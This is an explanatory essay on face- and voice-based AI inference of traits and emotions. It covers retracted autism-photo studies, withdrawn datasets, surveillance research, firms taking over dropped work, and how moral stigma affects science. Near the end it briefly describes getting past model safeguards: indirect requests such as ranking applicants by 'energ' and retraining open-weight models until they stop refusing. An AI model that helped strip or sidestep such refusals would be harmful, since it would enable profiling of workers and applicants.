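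Other scientists also took up the question. In a 2023 study summarised by Alshahrani and colleagues, Rasmussen and others trained a network on 5,230 photographs of Danish political candidates and predicted their ideology with 61% accuracy.

Work on personality moved into economics. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue used an algorithm to score the faces in LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 people with MBA degrees on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They found that these scores, which they called the "Photo Big 5", helped predict the rank of a person's business school and their later pay, seniority and job changes.

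The scores could predict all this without measuring personality. Employers also see faces, and if they favour people who look confident, a program that detects confident looks will predict pay. Graduates with more money may also have hired better photographers. Guenzel and colleagues thought the method could be useful to researchers and employers, but warned that using it to screen job applicants could lead to discrimination. That risk would grow if the scores predicted pay more accurately, because employers would be more tempted to use them.

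Stigma did not keep research on inferring character from faces out of respected institutions or journals, at least when researchers studied voters and managers instead of criminals. Kosinski is at Stanford, and four researchers at well-known business schools wrote the personality study.

### The autism photographs

In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children and labelled half of them autistic. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, he took pictures from "websites devoted to the subject of autism". He posted the collection on Kaggle, a Google site where people share data for machine learning. The Transmitter later found at least 90 publications that cited some version of it.

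Nobody could check whether any child in the pictures was autistic. The children's expressions, the lighting and the angles varied, which would have hidden any small difference in their features. Their families had very probably never agreed to the research. Dorothy Bishop, a retired Oxford professor of developmental neuropsychology, downloaded the files and thought "This is absolute bonkers." Piosenka had told an earlier critic that all the pictures were public, and asked how anyone could be more ethical than someone trying to help detect autism early.

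Springer Nature discovered the problem in autumn 2025, when separate inquiries into two suspicious papers led to the same photographs. It searched its publications and decided to retract 38 papers and book chapters. It also decided to remove the text of all but one, leaving only the retraction notice and details such as the title and authors.

By March 2026, Springer Nature had almost finished its retractions, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted*. IEEE had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, and Elsevier and PLOS had retracted others. Dozens of papers elsewhere still carried no warning.

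Springer Nature gave better reasons for these retractions than the notice on Hashemi and Hall's paper had, because they covered the soundness of the findings as well as how the data was obtained. Tim Kersjes, who works on research integrity at the company, cited the lack of consent but also said that the unreliable data "undermined the results and conclusions".

The retractions were not a judgment against studying the question. Gail Alvares, an Australian autism researcher, told The Transmitter that autism cannot be diagnosed from facial features, but that scientists may reasonably study whether the two are related because a fetus's face and brain develop at about the same time. Such studies would need consent, confirmed diagnoses and carefully controlled pictures. She said interest in the subject had peaked about five years earlier, so the research was apparently shrinking well before the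 retractions.

Kaggle had removed the collection by May 2022 for breaking the site's rules, but people kept using it. Piosenka put it on Google Drive, and other users posted copies. *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026) describes one copy that had grown to 3,374 pictures. Two of the papers that PLOS retracted in December 2025 had come out earlier that year, about three years after Kaggle removed the original.

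Smut Clyde, a pseudonymous blogger who investigates scientific fraud, suspects that many of these papers came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated articles to people who need publications. Suggestive evidence includes irrelevant references and descriptions of data that match no real collection. If the suspicion is right, 90 publications may represent much less than 90 pieces of research. Mills use whatever data is free and easy to download, so moral disapproval is unlikely to deter them unless editors start refusing the papers.

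Research on the faces of people who have had strokes may be next. Smut Clyde describes another Kaggle collection, which contains 1,024 "stroke faces" gathered from Google Images. They include drawings, celebrities and a plastic surgeon's before-and-after pictures. *Scientific Reports* has put a warning on one paper that used the collection.

### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

In April 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a huge collection of celebrities' faces, and researchers at Duke University took down DukeMTMC, camera footage of people on campus. Critics had objected to how the creators collected the pictures and how other people used them. Both collections were mainly for recognising or tracking individuals, not inferring their character.

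In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined 946 papers that cited either of these two collections, a third that was still available, or material built from any of the three. That material included trained models and derivative datasets, made by cropping, cleaning or relabelling existing pictures.

| After withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
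| Original pictures | Still on two public archives | No copy found |
| Derivative datasets still offering the pictures | 5 | 2 |
| Online repositories still offering trained models | 20 | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was typical, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative of it about 270 times in papers published in 2020, and DukeMTMC about 365 times. Peng and colleagues regard their figures as minimums because they kept finding derivatives that were not on their list. But some papers published in 2020 must have come from projects that began before April 2019. No one can know how often researchers would have used the two collections if they had stayed online, so withdrawal may have reduced their use without ending it.

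Trained models are especially hard to recall because they need only their weights to run and would keep working even if every photograph were deleted. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but just three of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues found kept that restriction.

The datasets' owners never clearly told people to stop using them. Microsoft said it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's ethics rules, but not on any official page, and the dataset's website stopped working. A student who had downloaded a derivative of the dataset might reasonably have thought the site was just poorly maintained.

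Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three collections. Seven of these brought the collections closer to the research on traits by adding new labels to the pictures. Four of the seven recorded gender and three recorded race or ethnicity. With published ethnicity labels, anyone can train an ethnicity classifier on faces gathered for another purpose.

### Surveillance in computer vision as a whole

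The broadest count covers computer vision in general. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025.

The researchers counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of surveillance terms. In the 1990s, patents cited 664 conference papers, and surveillance patents cited 50% of them. In the 2010s, patents cited 2,327 conference papers, and surveillance patents cited 79% of them. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of this rise came from growth in the number of papers cited by any patent, which reached three and a half times its earlier level. The rest came from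 the larger share cited by surveillance patents.

Kalluri and colleagues use a very wide definition of surveillance. It covers gathering or attending to "data connectable to other persons, whether individuals or groups". They counted four kinds of such data:

- parts of the body, such as faces and eyes
- whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping
- places where people live and work, including homes, offices and streets
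- other traces of a person, such as a sketch of someone's clothing

By this standard, software that helps a driverless car avoid pedestrians extracts human data, as does software that follows protesters. When Kalluri and colleagues read 100 papers and 100 patents closely, they found that 90% extracted data about people and 1% dealt only with other things. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which reproduces the press release for the *Nature* version, gives separate figures of 90% for the papers and 86% for the patents. These figures show that analysing people is a normal part of computer vision, but not that nine-tenths of the field works on spying. A patent could count as surveillance because it mentioned security cameras once in a long list of possible uses.

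The study also cannot show how the field responded to the condemnations. The latest papers it covers date from 2020, the year of the open letter on criminality and two years before Microsoft withdrew its emotion feature.

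## Where did the work go when well-known institutions dropped it?

Other organisations took over some of the work. After Google left a Pentagon drone project in 2018, other contractors reportedly carried it on, and a larger company hired the engineers of the crime-forecasting firm PredPol. But much similar work did not result from anyone's withdrawal. Prisons in England and Wales were scoring offenders by computer 15 years before Wu and Zhang posted their study of faces. General-purpose AI models can now guess emotions and traits without a dedicated research programme that an institution could drop.

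### How to tell whether work moved

Displacement is the movement of abandoned work to other people, firms, countries, funders or names. Finding similar work elsewhere does not prove it. Suppose an American firm stops selling emotion recognition software and a Korean firm starts selling some a year later. The Korean firm may have hired the American engineers, or it may have been developing its own product for years. Four kinds of evidence help to tell which:

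- **People:** engineers or researchers took jobs with the new organisation.
- **Code or data:** the new organisation acquired software, patents, trained models or datasets.
- **Money:** the funder that paid for the old work now pays for the new.
- **Customers:** buyers switched from the old supplier to the new one.

If any of these moved, the new work is connected with the old. It might still have happened anyway, so it also matters what the new organisation was doing before the old one withdrew. Displacement can be partial. If a company that ran 100 projects a year stops, and its rivals run 60 more than they otherwise would have, the withdrawal has still prevented 40. The test misses teams that copy a method from a published paper, because copying leaves no trace in hiring or sales records.

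### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage with AI to help choose targets. Google worked on it through a contractor, ECS Federal, which became public in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. At least a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

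Google's employees objected to Project Maven because it helped with drone strikes, not because the software was useless, and more accurate software would only have made the strikes easier. Google also gave up a contract that its executives had played down as worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Maven is therefore better evidence of the power of disapproval than the emotion features that HireVue and Microsoft dropped, which had never worked well.

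The Pentagon kept funding the project and found other suppliers. AI News (2019), citing Business Insider, reported in December that the data-analysis company Palantir had taken it up. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* also names Microsoft and Amazon. None of these accounts describes Google's engineers or code moving to the new contractors. The Pentagon may not have needed them, since other technology giants had sought the project before Google got it, according to The Intercept (2019). Google's refusal may have delayed the work, but by how much is unknown.

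After the Maven protest, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. It removed that pledge from its website in February 2025, more than six years later. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The two sides agreed that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said the Pentagon had no enforceable duty to respect those limits.

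Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000, but Google went ahead. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining position, and that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Many employees did not know about the contract.

The company could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. In 2018 Google had lost a contract by refusing. A company that refused in 2026 could expect to lose other business too, and to see a competitor do the work anyway. Displacement therefore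 affects decisions even before it happens, because managers who expect it have less reason to refuse.

### IBM's return to facial recognition

Companies also dropped facial recognition in response to similar protests, although it identifies people rather than guessing their character. In June 2020, during the demonstrations that followed the murder of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive told the US Congress that the company would no longer offer "general purpose" facial recognition. About two months later, IBM had a £7 million contract to supply a platform for running searches, including biometric ones, on British police databases, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*.

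A much larger contract followed in June 2023, when IBM agreed to build a biometrics platform for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, for £54.7 million, Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The Home Office's award notice (2023) divides the work into five stages. IBM would first take over fingerprint searches from the existing supplier, then add faces from immigration and passport records, and finally provide "facial matching for law enforcement".

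The system compares one photograph with many in a database. In September 2020 IBM called this the kind of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses. Three years later IBM denied any contradiction, saying that the system could not take in video, which is typically needed to pick faces out of a crowd, and that the company still did not sell general-purpose facial recognition.

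The point about video is valid, since searching for one suspect's photograph is less intrusive than scanning everybody in a street. The other answer depends on what "general purpose" means. If it means a product that any customer can buy for any use, a system built for one ministry falls outside the promise, but so would almost any large police contract.

In this case the work moved to IBM, the company that had renounced it. Fujitsu had built the existing platform (WRAL TechWire, 2023), and IBM took over the customer, the budget and the running of the software. Two companies had bid, so the Home Office would probably have found a supplier without IBM.

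Amazon and Microsoft have kept narrower promises for longer. Days after IBM's announcement, both stopped selling facial recognition to American police departments. Amazon's ban was initially for one year but was still in force when Wilding asked in 2023, and Microsoft's policy still barred use by or for state and local police in the United States. Because each company named a type of customer, outsiders can spot a breach much more easily than they could with a promise about "general purpose" technology.

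### PredPol's engineers and customers

PredPol sold American police forces software that forecast where crimes would happen. Critics argued that it kept sending patrols to districts police already watched heavily, and that the extra arrests there produced more data pointing to the same places. The firm renamed itself Geolitica. In December 2021 Gizmodo and The Markup published an analysis of millions of its predictions, showing that they disproportionately sent patrols to poor neighbourhoods where many people of colour lived.

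In 2023 SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, began acquiring parts of Geolitica. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* quotes WIRED's report that the deal covered staff, patents and customers. SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, told investors, "We have already hired their engineering team," and said the company would move Geolitica's customers to its own "patrol management" product.

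Geolitica is the clearest case of displacement here, because its engineers, patents and customers were all to move to one company, SoundThinking. But SoundThinking was already in the business. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, it had bought HunchLab, the other major predictive policing product, in 2018. Without Geolitica, it would probably have kept selling such software, with fewer engineers and customers.

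SoundThinking's patrol product, ResourceRouter, uses "AI-driven analysis" to choose where in their beat an officer should go, according to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual report to investors. A timer then shows how long the officer should stay, often 15 minutes, and the company expects the visit to deter crime for hours afterwards. The report describes the purpose as "crime prevention" and presents the product as a way to reduce over-policing. A city council that had banned "predictive policing" might not recognise ResourceRouter as an example of it, although the software uses data to decide where police should go before a crime happens.

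SoundThinking (2025) announced that ResourceRouter's customer base more than doubled in 2024. It gave no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen customers or far fewer, and some may have been former Geolitica customers. The company credited new features that give officers information such as building gate codes and warrants. A police chief could buy the product for those features and barely use its forecasts.

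PredPol probably had problems besides stigma. Techdirt reports that large police forces had dropped predictive software after finding that it barely changed where they sent officers. A firm with a bad reputation and a product of doubtful value is a natural target for a cheap takeover, and the buyer can keep the engineers under a different name.

### Predicting crime from official records

People who want to predict who will commit a crime can use convictions, age, addresses and other official records instead of photographs. Such methods were already in use when researchers were driven away from predicting criminality from faces. The Offender Assessment System in England and Wales, for example, has been in use since 2001. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, found that prison and probation services use it on more than 1,300 people a day to estimate their risk of reoffending. Its database held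 more than seven million scores, and the government planned to replace it with a new digital tool in 2026.

In April 2025 Statewatch revealed a more ambitious scheme, the Homicide Prediction Project. The Ministry of Justice was running it with the Home Office and the police forces of London and Greater Manchester, using police and government data to find people at risk of committing murder. The Decoder's *NGO warns against British murder prediction system* reports that the data covered hundreds of thousands of people, including victims of crime and people with mental health conditions. The project had also been renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment".

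The ministry called it a study to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide", according to Euronews' *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* (2025). Such a study is less alarming than a tool for police officers, but it could easily be turned into one, because a formula that links characteristics to risk can score anyone whose characteristics are on file.

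Murder is so rare that even a very good formula would mostly flag people who will never kill. Suppose, using invented numbers, the data covers 500,000 people, 50 of whom will kill someone in the next year, and the formula catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would flag 45 future killers and about 25,000 other people, or more than 550 for each killer. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more killers.

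The Coalition for Critical Technology's objection to labels also applies here, since arrest and conviction records partly reflect where police patrol. Yet British officials have used record-based scores daily for a quarter of a century, while a press release about faces caused an international scandal within days. This may be partly because people see past convictions, but not facial features, as a fair basis for suspicion. That view has some merit, because past offending is evidence about future offending, though it is weaker evidence when the police have recorded one group's offences more thoroughly than another's.

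Nothing suggests that the researchers, code or funding behind face-based crime prediction moved into these British projects. The stigma against judging people by their faces did not extend to the older method.

### Emotions in voices, wearables and chat

Companies have kept looking for ways to read emotions, often without cameras. In July 2026 the technology site 404 Media reported on a patent from Meta, the owner of Facebook, for a device that a person would wear all day and that would record and transcribe the wearer's speech. According to MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026), an AI program would then analyse the words together with the tone, pace, pauses and breathing. *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, 2026) also lists sighs and laughter as clues.

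A column in The Irish Times (2026) discusses Meta's patent alongside recent filings from three other companies. The Daily Upside's *Snap Patent Brings Emotion Detection to Workplace Surveillance* describes another filing, from the company behind Snapchat.

| Company | What the filing would analyse | Setting described |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Body language and facial expressions | Meetings |
| Amazon | Voice | None given |
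| Nvidia | Audio recordings | None given |
| Meta | The wearer's voice and surroundings | Everyday life |
| Snap | Employees' emotional state | Call centres and other workplaces |

Only the Microsoft and Snap filings are clearly about work. According to the column, most patents never become products, so the table shows what companies have thought of rather than what they sell. The column dates the Microsoft filing only to "the past few years", so it may have come before or after the company retired its emotion labels in 2022. Microsoft has been interested in the idea since at least 2012, when it sought a patent for judging people's moods in order to target advertisements at them, such as everyone who had been "happy for one hour", as Biometric Update reported. The company may have kept filing patents as it had before, even while it withdrew a product, and that would not count as displacement.

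Patent applications can still show what inventors expect employers to want. In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) studied applications for emotion recognition systems and warned that the systems' mistakes can be invisible and still influence important decisions about workers. Andalibi writes in The Conversation that some employers already use emotion software as though it were flawless.

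The start-up Imentiv AI offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices, according to The Irish Times. This is close to the scoring of applicants' faces that HireVue gave up in 2021. It looks like displacement, but showing that would take evidence that HireVue's staff, software or customers had moved to Imentiv AI.

*Employee monitoring vs listening* (Human Resources Director, October 2026) reported that AI can also read emotion and intent in written workplace chat. The claim came from Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics, which sells employee survey software and so has a commercial interest in the idea. In Granger's view, listening becomes monitoring when it is done in secret.

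Employers in Europe have a legal reason to prefer text, because the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work covers faces and voices but not the wording of messages. California's law has no such limit, so the same chat tool might be legal in Milan but illegal in Los Angeles. Switching from voice to text would satisfy the EU rule, but it would not give workers back the privacy that critics of emotion recognition wanted to protect.

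### Did surveillance research move to China?

People who oppose restrictions on AI research often warn that other countries will do the research instead. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (2022) provides some history. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, who work at or with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used a program to sort English-language papers from 2015 to 2019. They counted six subjects as surveillance: recognising faces, following a person from one camera to another, recognising actions, reading emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition.

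By this definition, which is far narrower than the one Kalluri and colleagues used, researchers published about 14,000 surveillance papers in those five years, or 5.5% of all computer vision papers. Researchers in China produced 36% of them in 2015 and 42% in 2019.

China's share of surveillance papers grew because its computer vision research grew overall. Surveillance made up 6% of the country's computer vision papers in both 2015 and 2019. In 2019 it made up 4% in the United States and the European Union, and between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China's true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out papers in Chinese.

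These figures end before the withdrawals of 2020, so they cannot show whether those withdrawals pushed work abroad. China's share was already rising by about 1.5 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have reached roughly 50% by 2024 even if no researchers, datasets or grants had left the West. Evidence of displacement would therefore have to show a rise beyond the earlier trend, preferably in the subjects that Western institutions had dropped.

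The national totals also don't show how closely researchers in different countries work together. Of 1,894 surveillance papers with an American author, 525 (about 28%) also had a Chinese author. If an American university told its staff to stop, a Chinese co-author could often continue with the same code and data. Wanquan Liu, a co-author of the Dalian study of minority faces, moved from Australia to China, but that does not show that he continued the same work there.

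### General-purpose models

Until recently, anyone who wanted to classify faces had to build a classifier. When Goel and colleagues adapted GPT-2 to label criminals in 2022, they needed more than 20,000 labelled pictures and had to retrain part of the model. Newer general-purpose models can answer plain-language questions about a photograph.

Models trained on huge numbers of pictures with accompanying text can learn to recognize emotions even if nobody sets out to build emotion recognition. People often write things like "delighted fans" under a photograph, so a model that learns to connect pictures with words also learns which faces people tend to call delighted. The same process can teach a model which faces people associate with wealth, illness or crime.

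In an OpenAI demonstration on 13 May 2024, a researcher showed ChatGPT his face and asked what he was feeling. It described him as "happy and cheerful with a big smile", according to *The prospect of ‘fully functional’ ERTs*, part of a study of emotion recognition technologies published by Leiden University. Viewers could see the smile, but the happiness was a guess, since someone presenting a new product to an audience has reasons to smile whatever he feels. The old problem with labels remains, because captions usually record the writer's impression rather than what the person in the picture felt.

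The test for displacement does not fit this case well, because a general-purpose model can do what an abandoned project did even if no engineer, dataset, grant or customer moves from one to the other. If every journal refused papers on emotion recognition, a manager could still upload a picture from a video call to such a model and ask whether an employee looked bored. There would be no paper to retract or specialised product to withdraw.

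Developers can still forbid such uses. In October 2025, OpenAI published rules that bar customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The rules also bar customers from using only personal traits or profiling to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Both bans closely follow the EU's AI Act, but OpenAI applies them to customers everywhere.

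Developers also train models to refuse, because a rule for customers does not stop a model from answering. In August 2024 OpenAI reported how GPT-4o responded when users asked it to guess things such as a speaker's personality, sexual preference or criminal history from a voice recording. The company wanted the model to refuse these requests, and to answer cautiously when asked about traits such as accent. Training raised the share of tests in which the model responded as intended from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one.

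OpenAI ran that test itself, on a model now more than two years old, and it covered voices, not faces. A tougher test of current models would include indirect requests. A manager might ask a model to rank five applicants by "energy" from their photographs, or to caption each photograph, and get much the same information without using the word "emotion".

Refusals also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and retrain it until it stops refusing. The developer would not see the questions and could not cut off the user.

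## How does moral stigma change what scientists study, and what does it cost?

Scientists often drop a disreputable subject before anyone tells them to. In *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) analysed interviews with 41 American academics and found that the constraint interviewees mentioned most often was the mere expectation of trouble. Because a project that nobody proposes leaves no rejection letter or retraction notice, the evidence comes mainly from asking scientists what they have avoided and from tracking how fields change after a scandal.

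### How disapproval reaches a project

Joanna Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz first published results from these interviews in *Science* in 2005. CBS News reported that half of the 41 scientists felt constrained by formal limits, such as the US ban on federal funding for most embryonic stem cell research, and that even more felt constrained by unspoken rules. HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* pointed out that formal rules are at least visible, so people can campaign to change them. The sample included ten sociologists, nine microbiologists and only one computer scientist, so the results may not carry over to AI.

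The academics had learned the unspoken rules largely from stories about colleagues who got into trouble. One addiction researcher described a colleague who had studied whether alcoholics could learn to drink moderately. A state agency withdrew the funding, and the colleague left the field. Another researcher's team decided not to study paying cocaine users to stay clean, although they thought it worked very well. Nobody had threatened them, but the researcher asked, "Can you imagine that being on the front page?"

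Suppose a doctoral student wants to build or test a program that reads emotions from faces. Several groups could obstruct the project, but only if the student needs something from them.

| Who might object | What they can do | Who can ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors and collaborators | Warn that the subject will ruin a career, or decline to take part | People with a willing team |
| Ethics boards | Refuse or delay approval | Firms and hobbyists who need no approval |
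| Funders | Reject a proposal or end a grant | Firms with customers or private investors |
| Organisations that hold data | Refuse access | Anyone who owns the data or can download it |
| Reviewers and editors | Reject the paper | Anyone who posts it online or keeps it secret |
| Employers | Discipline or fail to promote | People whose employer wants the work |
| Students | Protest, or avoid the laboratory | Organisations that do not teach |

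Unlike a university researcher, who needs most of these people, a company with its own money and data needs few of them. Large companies still have reputations to protect, which is partly why Microsoft withdrew its emotion labels, but a small firm that sells only to police forces may have little to lose.

A moral objection can also look like a technical one. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which ethics boards received otherwise identical proposals to study discrimination either against white men or against women and minorities. The boards were more likely to reject the proposals about white men. They gave reasons such as small sample size, but did not apply them consistently.

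Organisations can use the same powers to avoid embarrassment. An industrial psychologist told Kempner and colleagues about a student who wanted to survey employees about sexual harassment but changed her thesis topic because too few companies would allow it. An employer that uses emotion recognition could also turn away an independent tester.

### Researchers attacked in Congress

Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied what scientists did after a political attack on their grants. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment to cancel five grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behaviour. It failed by two votes. That October a congressional aide mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, and a conservative Christian lobby group later said it had written the list.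 The NIH reviewed the grants, defended them all and cancelled none.

Two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and sent a survey to all 162. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said they now removed provocative words like "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of their grant applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one explained. Seventeen percent had dropped studies or not renewed them, and 7% had redesigned studies to seem less provocative. One researcher gave up studying single people from sexual minorities and turned to married heterosexual couples.

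Four people changed jobs because of the affair. Two took jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research. About 10% said the attack had made them more determined to finish and publicise their work, but even they censored parts of their proposals.

Researchers most often responded by changing the wording and continuing the work. This hides the effect on the field, because a search of grant titles for "sex workers" will miss a study that calls them "women at risk".

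Kempner had no comparison group, so she could not show what her participants would have studied if nobody had attacked them. They were also recalling decisions from years earlier, and three people refused to take part because they feared a subpoena. Some researchers in the area felt little pressure. Lawrence Finer of the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, told ABC News for *'Chilling Effect'* that his team had still felt able to seek public funding.

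The NIH researchers also thought their attackers were wrong, which gave them a reason to carry on quietly. Disapproval from colleagues may have a stronger effect, because a researcher who shares it has no reason to disguise the work and continue. A sociologist in the earlier interviews refused to study genetics and IQ "even if there were a billion dollars available", and several others described avoiding such questions as part of being a sociologist.

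### Does a retraction hurt the rest of the field?

Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, used citations rather than people's memories to measure the damage to related research. For 1,104 biomedical retractions, they used subject keywords to find closely related papers published before each retraction. They then compared citations to these papers with citations to neighbouring papers in the same journal issues.

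Retracted papers lost 69% of their citations. Related, unretracted papers lost about 6%, and the loss grew over time. When the retracted findings were worthless, scientists also published fewer new papers in the field, and NIH funding fell even more sharply.

The reason for the retraction made a large difference. Related papers lost no citations when the retraction left the findings intact, for example because a publisher had printed a paper twice or the authors lacked permission to publish valid data. If AI research works the same way, a retraction for missing ethics approval, like Hashemi and Hall's, would do little to discourage others from studying the subject.

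Citations to a line of research may fall because of stigma or because scientists have learned that it is less promising than they had thought. To separate the two explanations, Azoulay and colleagues looked only at retractions that had completely invalidated a paper's findings. On average, related papers lost about 8% of their citations when the retraction was for deliberate deception and none when it was for an honest mistake. Since the findings were invalid in both cases, the difference suggests that scientists did not want to be associated with a fraud. They may also have suspected more fraud in the field.

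Company scientists were as ready as academics to stop citing the retracted papers, but they hardly reduced their citations to the related ones. Azoulay and colleagues think this is because academics have more to fear from their peers' low opinion, while companies will pursue a subject as long as it might lead to a product. If they are right, stigma may do little to restrain commercial research.

Junior scientists seem to suffer most from moral stigma. Matt Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* summarises a 2019 study of how a retraction affects citations to the authors' other papers. The most eminent tenth of authors lost almost no citations, while the others lost a significant number. A famous professor can therefore take on a disreputable subject at much less risk than a doctoral student.

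### Censorship with good intentions

Clark and colleagues define scientific censorship as obstructing ideas for reasons other than poor quality. They argue that scientists often do this to one another, and that many mean well. A supervisor may steer a student away from a dangerous subject to protect the student, and a reviewer may reject a program for recognising Uyghurs to protect Uyghurs.

The article cites a survey of American academics in which 34% said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. It also cites 64 cases of scholars targeting their peers over research, nearly all involving concerns about harm. Those cases came from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group that employed some of the article's 39 authors.

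The article relies on other people's data for its argument, and its definition is hard to apply to research on predicting criminality from faces, because reviewers could reject that research for both bad data and bad purposes. Clark and colleagues also allow, as an exception, that it may be reasonable to weigh the harm before publishing research that demonstrably raises the risk of a catastrophe such as nuclear war or a pandemic.

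Most scientists say they oppose suppressing research because of its conclusions. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) asked professors to rate grounds for retraction from 0 (never legitimate) to 100 (always legitimate). Missing ethics approval scored 80 on average, while moral concern that the conclusions could harm vulnerable groups scored 30. In a study by Kempner and colleagues two decades earlier, 36 of 41 academics agreed that editors should reject unethically gathered data, but only two agreed that editors should reject results that clashed with society's norms. This difference helps explain why Yves Moreau got further by asking about consent than by objecting to the purpose of the Chinese studies.

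Yet the psychologists feared the consequences of sharing their beliefs on ten taboo subjects. On average, they rated the risk of being attacked on social media at 64 out of 100, of being ostracized at 55 and of being fired at 18. Tenured professors censored themselves as much as untenured ones, perhaps because tenure does not protect them from ostracism. A hostile minority may therefore deter people from speaking even when most of their colleagues would defend them. But only 470 of the 4,603 professors invited took part, and those who felt most strongly may have been more likely to reply.

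### What useful work might be lost?

Supporters of emotion recognition point to its possible medical and safety uses. The review *Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism* (2024) recommended building separate models for different forms of autism and involving autistic people and their families in the design. It also warned that bright displays, loudspeakers and touch sensors could distress some users. If the whole subject became shameful, researchers would find it harder to recruit the people who could prevent such mistakes.

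So far there is little evidence of a large medical loss. Researchers still publish on emotion recognition, and the EU's ban exempts medical and safety uses. A smaller but clearer loss came when Microsoft retired its emotion labels and reserved them for "controlled accessibility scenarios" (quoted in invidis, 2022). An outside developer who wanted to make a rival to Microsoft's Seeing AI app could no longer simply buy them.

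Stigma may also discourage outsiders from testing products already on sale. Without outside tests, customers have only the vendor's figures. Some critics distrust such tests. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), an analysis of American policy, argues that discussing emotion recognition only in terms of fairness and bias "risks legitimizing the inherent premise of the technology". A vendor could advertise a finding that its program treats Black and white faces equally, even if the program cannot tell what anyone feels. But testers can also check whether the program can recognize emotion at all. AI Now's 2019 call for a ban did not cover research.

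Even people willing to test these systems may have trouble getting access to them. In 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before using its facial recognition, and limited who could use it and for what. The rule may keep out abusers, but it also means independent testers need the company's permission.

Stigma could also leave errors uncorrected. Suppose scientists run ten equally good studies of a disputed claim, and six count against it. If disapproval keeps four of those six from being published, readers will see four studies for the claim and two against, and will probably believe something false. Clark and colleagues make this argument about taboo findings in general, and add that if respectable scientists leave a subject, extremists may be the only people discussing it.

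Useful findings can disappear along with bad ones. Azoulay and colleagues describe the case of Woo-Suk Hwang, a South Korean scientist who falsely claimed in a 2005 paper to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the fraud came out, the South Korean government cut its investment in stem cell research for five years, and some scientists elsewhere left the field. In 2007 a Harvard team showed that some of the paper's lesser claims pointed to other useful ways of producing stem cells.

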